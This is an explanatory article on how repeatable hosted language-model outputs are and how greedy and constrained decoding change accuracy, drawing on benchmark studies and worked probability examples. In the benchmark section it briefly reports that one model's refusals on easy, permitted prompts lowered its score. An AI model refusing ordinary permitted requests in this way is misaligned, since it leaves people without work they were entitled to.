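Customers of a hosted service can't choose its kernels, but they can measure how repeatable its output is. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running every question ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They defined two measures of agreement. TARr@10 is the share of questions whose ten responses were identical character for character, and TARa@10 is the share whose ten responses gave the same final answer.

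They also counted how many questions a model got right at least once in ten runs and how many it got right every time, which are the observed pass@10 and pass^10. These are some of their results for prompts that included worked examples, in percent:

| Model and task | TARr@10 | TARa@10 | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 46.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
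| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, professional accounting | 76.6 | 91.1 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 0.0 | 7.0 | 75.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o's wording varied on more than half of the direction-following questions, but its answers almost never did. In mathematics, its answer changed at least once on half of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more repeatable in accounting, but it gave the same wrong answer ten times on about 42% of the questions (TARa@10 minus the last column).

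On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs, so a benchmark score from a single run can mislead. Longer outputs were less stable, perhaps because each token is another chance to diverge. When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic, which suggests that the variation comes from the servers.

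In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven newer commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. Every service returned different text for at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one verdict. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which something changed within the first day. The top row is for Suzuki's own batch-invariant server.

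| Model and service | Temperature 0 | Verdict | Passages cited as evidence | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | used | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | used | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 |
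| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | rejected | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The models that didn't accept a temperature of zero ran at their default settings, so ordinary random sampling may explain much of their variation. It can't explain the difference between the two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5, which used the same model version and settings. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic document-assessment system, which is a reason to want independent confirmation, but the comparison between those two rows doesn't involve that product.

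### Disappearing settings and changing models

Customers now have fewer ways to ask for repeatable output. In a guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google describes temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated and tells developers to remove them. Google had previously advised only leaving them unchanged, in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a request that still contains them won't produce an error. Suzuki, citing Google's documentation, reports that models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore the settings. A developer can therefore keep requesting temperature zero without noticing that it has no effect. Some Anthropic models return an error instead, which is less convenient but makes the problem easier to notice.

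Even perfect arithmetic can't make an answer repeatable if the provider changes the model. Providers sometimes announce such changes. Suzuki cites an October 2026 notice that Google would automatically send requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so an unchanged program would get a different model. Other changes are visible only in the output. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on every prompt in all five runs each day, but one or two verdicts, depending on the service, differed on the second day. Testing for only one day would have missed this. The model's name stayed the same, and Suzuki couldn't tell whether the model, the software or the hardware had changed.

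Organizations that need the same output for years can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and archive it with its software. Even then, the right GPU may become hard to find. European rules require manufacturers to keep a medical device's technical documents for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants, and Suzuki expects the stored outputs to outlast the hardware that produced them.

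### What repeatability is good for

Repeatable output makes debugging easier. An engineer can reproduce a customer's strange answer without recreating the server's load at the time. It also helps with bugs in the serving software that appear only at certain batch sizes.

In regression testing, a team reruns old cases after a change, and if the output is repeatable, it can tell which differences the change caused. Suzuki's move to a new GPU changed 34 of 776 verdicts, and all 34 were due to the move. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna through Azure gave different verdicts 13.7% of the time. At that rate, rerunning 776 cases on an unmodified system would change about 106 verdicts, which would make 34 real changes hard to pick out.

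Auditors want to know what a decision was based on. A stored answer shows what the decision-maker saw. If the system is repeatable, an auditor can also regenerate the answer from the archived documents and confirm that the recorded system produces it. Suzuki argues that this is a useful engineering standard for regulated work, though not one that the rules require.

Repeatability can also matter when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. In this method, one program samples answers from the model, and a second adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment assumes that both programs assign the same probability to each answer. If their kernels add numbers in different orders, the probabilities differ slightly, and the training program is learning from answers that came from a slightly different model. The usual correction weights each answer $y$ to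 a prompt $x$ by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{sample}}(y \mid x)}$$

Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. In the first, which had no correction, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. The second used the correction, and training went smoothly. In the third, the company made the two programs agree in every bit, so $w$ was always exactly 1, and training went smoothly without the correction.

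## What repeatability does to accuracy

Fixed seeds, batch-invariant kernels and caches all make a system repeat an answer, but none of them checks whether the answer is right. Accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how the system picks the answer it repeats.

### Freezing one random answer

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly on 90% of runs. Its operator runs every question once, saves the answers, and returns the saved answer from then on. About 900 of the saved answers are right, so the expected accuracy is still 90%. The measures for repeated attempts change a lot:

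| | New sample every time | One frozen sample per question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| All four attempts right (pass^4) | 65.6% | 90% |
| At least one of four right (pass@4) | 99.99% | 90% |

Freezing a model's answers makes a model like A in the earlier comparison, which can fail on any question, behave like B, which always fails on the same ones. Each question is then answered either correctly on all four attempts or incorrectly on all four.

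The same thing happens with any mixture of easy and hard questions. If the model's success rate on question $i$ is $p_i$, and there are $N$ questions, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The left side is the average pass^k, the middle is the expected accuracy, and the right side is the average pass@k. Freezing makes both outer values equal to the expected accuracy, which doesn't change.

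Trying ten seeds on 100 test questions and keeping the best one doesn't improve accuracy on new questions. If the success rate is 90% on every question, the best of the ten seeds will get about 94 right on average, but it will average 90% on new questions because a lucky draw on one question doesn't help with the next. Freezing does make it practical for a person to improve accuracy by going through the saved answers and correcting the wrong ones, since each needs correcting only once.

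### Greedy decoding can raise or lower accuracy

Greedy decoding is repeatable too (on a deterministic server), but it always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, so it can change the accuracy. If a question has a one-token answer, and the right token has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one has 0.4, sampling at temperature 1 is right 60% of the time and greedy decoding is always right. If the probabilities are swapped, sampling is right 40% of the time and greedy decoding is always wrong. Over a benchmark, greedy decoding gains accuracy on the first kind of question and loses it on the second.

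As the earlier example with "Yes" and "No" showed, greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text, so it can fail even when the right answer is the likeliest one. Suppose the right answer starts with token A, and two different wrong answers start with token B:

| Answer | Route | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer 1 | B | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer 2 | B | 0.3 |

Suppose a model's first token is either A, which has probability 0.4 and leads to the right answer, or B, which has probability 0.6 and leads to a wrong one. Greedy decoding always picks B, so it is always wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature for the first token to 0.5 reduces the probability of A to 0.31, so making the output less random also makes it less accurate. If B led to the right answer and A to a wrong one, greedy decoding would always be right,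 and sampling at temperature 1 would be right 60% of the time.

This matters most for models that write out their reasoning first, because many different texts can end in the same answer. The probability of an answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is the total for all the texts $y$ that reach it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y)=a} p(y \mid x)$$

Majority voting takes the most common answer from several samples to estimate which answer has the highest total probability across all the texts that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows a single text, so it doesn't add up these probabilities.

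### Measurements at temperature zero

Since the effect could go either way, it needs measuring. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson compared temperature zero with the default temperature on 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 60 templates for Python exercises, such as writing a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. Filling in different positions gave 100 versions of that exercise, and the full set had 6,000 questions. Each model answered every question five times at each temperature, and the researchers ran the code on fixed tests and random inputs.

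Temperature zero made little difference to accuracy, but in some models it clearly raised the share of questions answered correctly on all five runs. Honarvar and colleagues expressed the differences as Cliff's delta, which pairs every template's score at temperature zero with every template's score at the default. Delta is the share of pairs in which the temperature-zero score is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. They treated absolute values below 0.147 as negligible.

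| Model | Right at least once in five runs | Right on all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.10 | +0.21 |
| CodeGemma 7B | −0.32 | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

As in the freezing example, the first two models got more questions right on every run at temperature zero, and fewer right on at least one run. CodeGemma therefore also got more questions wrong on all five runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy changed by +0.12, which is too small to be meaningful.

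The study could have missed small changes in accuracy. Its statistical test treated the two sets of 60 scores as unrelated, although they came from the same 60 templates. A paired test would have been more sensitive. The models are also old, and nobody can repeat the comparison on newer ones that ignore or reject the temperature setting.

### Does greedy decoding hide what a model can do?

Joshi and colleagues make the much stronger claim that "deterministic inference kills" abilities a model has, because greedy decoding shows only one of the many answers the model could give.

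In one experiment, researchers tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They used both the original test items and rewritten versions with the same correct answers. A model's robustness ratio is its average accuracy on the rewritten items divided by its accuracy on the originals. GPT-4o's ratios were 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding and 0.87 to 0.93 with the majority answer from ten samples at temperature 0.7. Most other models showed the same pattern, but not on every task. For example, Vicuna-7B was slightly more robust with greedy decoding when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

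In a second experiment, open-weight models classified the sentiment of reviews and Reddit comments and judged whether they were sarcastic. Most models scored 8 to 22 percentage points higher with a majority vote of 16 samples than with greedy decoding.

Both experiments compare one greedy answer with a vote of ten or sixteen samples, so they mix the effect of randomness with the effect of voting. A fairer test of randomness would compare one greedy answer with one random sample. The paper's results suggest that most of the gain comes from voting. Mistral-7B gained about 10 points on sentiment with the best settings, but the gain fell rapidly towards zero with fewer than four samples.

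Voting also works with repeatable output. A system on a deterministic server could draw 16 samples with 16 fixed seeds and return the same majority answer every time. The experiments are evidence against relying on a single greedy answer, a much narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

The size of the gains is also hard to explain for such short answers. If a model replies with one letter, temperature doesn't change which letter is most probable, so a large vote will usually pick the same letter as greedy decoding. A gain of 10 or 20 points needs some other cause, such as labels that take several tokens or text that the model writes before the label. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that voting can approach perfect accuracy on a question when single samples are right between 30% and 70% of the time. With two labels, however, voting lowers accuracy when single samples are right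 less than 50% of the time. If each sample is right 40% of the time, a vote of nine is right only 27% of the time, and larger votes do worse.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text reports that LLaMA-3 8B gained about 20 points on a sentiment task, from roughly 55% to 75%, but a later chart shows a gain of about 6 points on sentiment. The caption of the figure meant to show the accuracy curves still contains the word "Placeholder". The paper is therefore weak evidence for how much accuracy greedy decoding loses.

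Its basic mechanism is sound, though, and the example with tokens A and B shows how it works. Joshi and colleagues use the term "hidden majority" for cases where the right answer is the most common one among the samples but the greedy answer is wrong. They found that voting helped most when a model's samples disagreed moderately, and added little when nearly all the samples agreed or were spread evenly over the labels. The strongest open model, LLaMA-3 70B, gained only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

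One greedy run is a poor test of a system that will use sampling. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply on 1% of samples, a single greedy run will probably miss it. Greedy runs are the right test for a system that runs with greedy decoding, but testers need to try many wordings of each request.

Disagreement between samples is also useful information. For reasoning to be reliable, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires, among other things, that independent repetitions not contradict each other when the system claims to be certain. It doesn't require identical answers. A user of a frozen system can't check for such contradictions, because every repetition returns the same text.

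### Easy questions that models fail every time

The amount that repeatability could help current models depends on how many of their errors appear in some runs but not others. Kelly and colleagues provide the best measurements of this, from 18 models released in 2026.

The questions are meant to be easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, and the variants in a family might rename things or change a picture's layout. At least three of four people had to solve each family's original prompt without tools. Every model answered all 544 prompts six times, at its provider's default sampling settings.

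These are the results for six of the models, in percent. The last column requires 16 right answers, four for each prompt in a family.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
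| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Small differences in accuracy became large ones in the last column. Claude Opus 5.5, which is not in the table, was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Part of the 29.4-point gap came from refusals, which counted as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

Freezing would, on average, raise each model's pass^4 to its pass@1 in the table. GPT-6 Luna would gain about 14 points, from 60.9% to 74.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain only 0.3 points, because it already gets nearly the same prompts right and wrong on every run.

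On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts it got right on one to five runs. Freezing can't fix the first half, and it fixes only part of the second because some of the frozen answers will be wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, treating the four prompts in a family as independent gives an estimated family pass^4 of 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, close to the measured 80.5%. Using the frozen score of 95.6% for each prompt raises the estimate to 83.5%, which would still leave most of the gap to 100%.

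Six runs can't exactly separate consistent failures from intermittent ones. A model with a 10% success rate on a prompt will fail all six runs 53% of the time, so some prompts counted as consistent failures would occasionally succeed. More runs would reclassify some of them as intermittent failures.

How the researchers chose the prompts matters more. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four runs, and they filtered the variants similarly. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, where they would presumably do better. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the researchers didn't select for most of the failures in the results.

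Many failures had little to do with chance in sampling. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced 11. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A model that counts five mugs in a picture of four will give the wrong number however repeatable its output is.

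Longer reasoning reduced some errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. On mathematical and symbolic tasks it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The model was still sampling at high effort, so its output was no more deterministic in principle. Its results were more consistent because it was right more often.

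Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family. In most families where one of these models failed at all, it had trouble with just one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every run. A developer who tests one version of a question and gets six right answers in a row could easily miss the version that fails.

### Consistency scores for agents

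Rabanser and colleagues ran a similar test on agents, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so for those models the variation came from the servers rather than from deliberate sampling.

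Their outcome-consistency score comes from the variance of the results on each task. If $\hat p_t$ is the measured success rate on task $t$, the variance is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which can be at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the task's score:

$$1-\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{0.25} = (2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two. An agent that always fails therefore gets the maximum score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2 because chance produces some lopsided results.

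Consistency was modest for all the models, even at temperature zero, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs more varied.

The small models' consistency may also come from failing more tasks every time, since the formula counts repeated failure as consistent. Suppose a weak agent always solves 10 tasks out of 100, always fails 80 and succeeds half the time on the other 10. Its true consistency is 0.9 and its accuracy is 15%. A stronger agent that always solves 60, always fails 10 and succeeds half the time on the other 30 has a consistency of 0.7 and an accuracy of 75%. Anyone choosing an agent by its consistency score would pick the weak one. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how much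 of each model's consistency came from repeated successes.

Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the customer-service benchmark's 50 airline tasks, which is why only 26 remained. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one, every agent was significantly more accurate on the corrected set, but consistency was not reliably higher. The formula helps to explain why. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer five times is marked wrong five times, and five failures get the same consistency score as five successes.

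The researchers also tested rewording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, and capped the ratio at 1. This ratio varied substantially between models. Most agents coped better with technical faults, such as tools that timed out or returned errors, than with reworded requests.

Even this ratio can miss changes, because it compares averages. Suppose an agent is given ten tasks and solves only tasks 1 to 5 with the original wording and only tasks 6 to 10 with the new wording. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the ratio is a perfect 1, although the result of every task has changed.

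## How constrained decoding works and when it can change an answer

At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format, so the model can only produce text in that format. This changes which answers are possible, whereas seeds, greedy decoding and caches affect which of the possible answers a user gets.

Developers use constrained decoding mostly when another program has to read the answer. These programs often expect JSON, a text format for named values, and one missing quotation mark can make them reject the whole answer. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. A model might reply `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`. A person can understand this, but JSON requires quotation marks around names and text and forbids a comma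 after the last value. With constrained decoding, the model writes `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`.

### The blocking algorithm

The developer provides a grammar, which is a set of rules defining the valid texts, or a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each may hold. Software turns this into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the answer piece by piece and changes state as it goes. The state determines what may come next. Each new token then takes four steps:

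1. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
2. The automaton's state shows which tokens leave at least one valid ending possible.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks a token, and the automaton reads it.

As a formula, with $A_t$ for the set of allowed tokens at step $t$:

$$p_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{Z_t} \qquad\qquad Z_t = \sum_{w \in A_t} p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

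The term $\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise. The feasible mass $Z_t$ is the share of the model's unconstrained probability that falls on allowed tokens.

Say a schema allows only `{"unit":"C"}` and `{"unit":"F"}`, and the model would write everything between the opening brace and the letter correctly anyway. Blocking then matters at two steps:

| Step | Model's probabilities | Feasible mass | After blocking |
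|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "The" 0.6, `{` 0.3, "Sure" 0.1 | 0.3 | `{` 1 |
| Unit | C 0.5, F 0.3, K 0.2 | 0.8 | C 0.625, F 0.375 |

Constrained decoding works with both greedy decoding and sampling, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out. It needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Hosted services didn't give their customers these probabilities, but several providers now run constrained decoding on their own servers.

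The hard part is finding the allowed tokens quickly. Tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. One token might be `tru`, which is part of `true`, and another might be `}]`, which closes two structures. Checking tens of thousands of tokens from scratch would take seconds per step, so engines prepare tables in advance. Some decisions also depend on much earlier text. In a grammar for sums, a closing parenthesis may follow `(1` but not `1`, so the engine must track which parentheses are open.

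### What the guarantee covers

If the engine works properly and the model finishes its answer, the answer matches the schema, but its content can still be wrong. For example, the Paris answer would pass even if the trip lasted five days.

A constrained answer can still be invalid if the model doesn't finish it. Most services limit the number of tokens, and an answer that stops at `{"city":"Par` is the start of valid JSON but isn't valid itself. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) that a model may keep opening brackets forever, since each new bracket leaves a valid ending possible. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues had the small model Qwen3.5-2B solve school mathematics problems in JSON, and only 88.4% of its constrained answers could be parsed. The likely cause is their limit of 600 tokens, which could cut off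 a long explanation before the closing brace.

Engines also have bugs. A checker may allow a token that cannot lead to valid output, which breaks the form, or block a token that it should allow, which can remove a correct answer. Bhat and colleagues report that earlier tests found both kinds of error in published engines. In those tests, the widely used engine XGrammar failed to compile one grammar and got stuck or crashed on others.

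Bhat and colleagues proved that one algorithm makes neither error, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. After any valid beginning, the algorithm allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid text, and it lets the model stop only when the text is complete. The algorithm comes from *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), and the proof revealed a bug in the published version. For a pattern that accepts "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, that version let the model stop after "ab", because reading the "b" returned the automaton to its starting state, where stopping was always allowed. The corrected version uses a separate starting state.

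One condition of the proof is that the grammar must have a separator, such as a line break, that ends any word or number and has no other meaning. Python and YAML may not qualify because spacing carries meaning in them. The developer must also supply the automata and prove that they meet the conditions, which Bhat and colleagues did for a simple version of JSON. They wrote part of the verified program for clarity rather than speed, so developers who use a faster engine still rely on testing.

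### Why blocking can't make an allowed answer less likely

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking never reduces the chance of a correct answer, under certain conditions. They hold the prompt $x$ and the model's reasoning $R$ fixed and constrain only the final answer $Y$. Multiplying the blocking formula over the answer's $T$ tokens gives

$$P_C(Y \mid x,R) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t \mid x,R,y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{P(Y \mid x,R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(Y \mid x,R)$$

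for any answer the grammar allows. Each $Z_t$ is a share of the total probability, so it is at most 1, and so is their product. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make the probability smaller. The probability rises if the model had put any probability on a blocked token along the way.

In the temperature example, the model would write `{"unit":"C"}` with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 without constraints. The allowed tokens have total probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 at the two steps, so blocking all other tokens raises the probability of this output to 0.15 / (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.625. If a task has several correct answers and the grammar allows all of them, blocking makes none of them less likely, so the total probability of a correct answer can't fall.

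Greedy decoding can't lose a correct answer in this way if the answer was already valid, because blocking removes only tokens that greedy decoding wouldn't have picked.

The inequality also holds for wrong answers. For example, the probability of `{"unit":"F"}` rises from 0.09 to 0.375, because blocking divides the probability of the invalid outputs among all the valid ones, right or wrong.

### When the conditions fail

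Constrained decoding fails most clearly when the grammar excludes the correct answer. If the right unit is kelvin, the schema above reduces the probability of the right answer to zero. A grammar can also exclude a correct answer because of how the answer is formatted. Nguyen and colleagues describe models that put their JSON inside a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that sets off a block of code. Many developers would accept the fenced JSON, but a schema for plain JSON blocks it at the first character.

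Whether blocking helps can therefore depend on what the reader can accept. Suppose the right unit is C, and the model names it in a sentence 90% of the time after opening with "The" or "Sure". Blocking then lowers the chance of getting the right unit from 78% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15) to 62.5% for a person who accepts sentences, but raises it from 15% to 62.5% for a program that can read only JSON.

The proof also assumes that the reasoning is unconstrained. Many schemas include a "reason" field, so the constraint applies while the model is reasoning. For instance, a JSON string can't contain a literal line break. Suppose a model reasons over several lines 60% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it reasons on one line and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 74%. If blocking line breaks forces all the reasoning onto one line, accuracy falls to 50%.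 Correct single-line solutions become more likely, as the inequality requires, but correct multi-line ones disappear. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a constraint that removes some good reasoning and some bad could raise or lower accuracy.

Comparing answers with and without constrained decoding is also misleading if the prompt changes. Developers who turn on constrained decoding usually also tell the model to answer in JSON, which changes every token's probability before the decoder blocks any tokens. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), most of the accuracy that open-weight models lost came from this instruction rather than from the blocking.

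Blocking invalid tokens before applying top-p can also remove the right answer. Suppose a valid but wrong token has probability 0.85, the right one has 0.06, and many invalid tokens share the other 0.09. With a top-p of 0.9 and no blocking, the software keeps both the wrong token and the right one. If it blocks the invalid tokens first, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.93. That exceeds 0.9, so top-p keeps only the wrong token. Applying top-p before blocking avoids this.

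### Blocking is not the same as discarding invalid answers

Another way to get valid output is to let the model write freely, discard anything invalid and try again. This preserves the model's relative probabilities for the valid texts. Blocking tokens during generation doesn't, because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

Suppose a model's first token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. Outputs that start with a are valid only 1% of the time and give the wrong answer, while outputs that start with b are always valid and correct.

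| | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| Blocking | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Discarding and redrawing | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0 |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid ending, so blocking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Once the model has chosen a, blocking forces it into the rare valid ending. Discarding removes most of the runs that start with a, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) = 0.917.

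The inequality holds here because the correct answer still has probability 0.1 with blocking. But without blocking, 89% of outputs are invalid, and a program can detect that and try again. With blocking, those runs end in a wrong answer that is valid, so checking the format won't reveal the error. Retrying until an output is valid is slower. It takes about nine attempts on average here, and would take about 1,000 if only one output in 1,000 were valid.

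Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, produced the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it got right about 90% of the time. When they used blocking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings starting with 1, the string ended in 1 only 30% of the time. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

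The effect occurs even in a model that gives every five-digit string the same probability. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through this case with the same grammar in *The Parser Already Knows*. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two methods agree on the next token exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending if the model continues without constraints. If the highest of these chances is 2% above the lowest, blocking can shift at most 10 percentage points of probability at that step. In the example with a and b, the highest chance is 100 times the lowest. A model that already writes good JSON will nearly always finish validly whichever allowed token comes next, so blocking should distort its choices very little.

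### Feasible mass and distortion

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, use feasible mass to measure how far blocking pushes a model from its usual behavior. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. At a single step it equals

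$$\log \frac{1}{Z_t}$$

and the distortion of a whole answer is the sum over its steps, averaged over the answers that the constrained model gives. A feasible mass of 1 adds nothing, and a feasible mass of 0.01 adds 4.6.

In the example with a and b, the first step has a feasible mass of 1, and the step after a has a feasible mass of 0.01. Blocking reaches that second step 90% of the time, so its average distortion is 0.9 × log(1/0.01) = 4.1. Discarding invalid answers and redrawing gives a distortion of log(1/0.109) = 2.2. Blocking makes the smallest change that works at each step, but these changes add up to more than the smallest change that works for the whole answer.

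Low feasible mass doesn't in itself favor wrong answers. If every valid answer had to pass through the same step with a feasible mass of 0.01, blocking would multiply all their probabilities by 100 and leave their proportions unchanged. The proportions change when the product of feasible masses differs between answers. For example, blocking multiplies the probability of the valid answer after a by 100 but leaves that of the answer after b unchanged.

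Reddy and colleagues are also concerned that blocking can force a model to write text it would rarely produce. In their example, a model that would usually write "The answer is 14." has to begin with `{"answer":` instead. The feasible mass is near zero for the first few tokens, and the model then has to fill in the answer from an unfamiliar starting point. In one case, it gave the wrong answer, 27, a probability of 0.46. Redrawing wouldn't help, because every valid output has the same opening and the model would fill in the rest with the same probabilities. Reddy and colleagues instead have the model write an unconstrained draft first and then convert it to JSON with the draft in view. This makes the required tokens more likely, and in that case the probability of the correct answer, 14, rose to nearly 1.

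### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the goal of matching discard-and-redraw, ideally without its cost, grammar-aligned decoding. The target is the model's own distribution over whole texts, restricted to the valid ones. To reach it one token at a time, the software would weight each token by $c$, the probability that the model would go on to finish validly without constraints:

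$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{\le t})}{\sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{<t}, w)}$$

For a and b, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which gives b the desired probability of 0.917 after normalization. Ordinary blocking in effect treats every $c$ above zero as 1. Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are far too many.

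Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates $c$ from earlier draws. It starts as ordinary blocking and records how much probability it blocks along each path it tries. After its first visit to a, where 99% of the probability that follows is invalid, it would lower its estimate of $c$ from 1 to 0.01. The next draw would then choose b with probability 0.917. The first draw is the same as under ordinary blocking, so ASAp doesn't help when only one answer is needed.

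With real grammars, learning takes much longer. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B, mostly for small programming tasks. On a problem about combining names, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 of ordinary blocking's. On a problem about extracting initials, 69 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 363 of blocking's. ASAp was still far from its target on the second problem, and blocking happened to favor the most likely output. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems.

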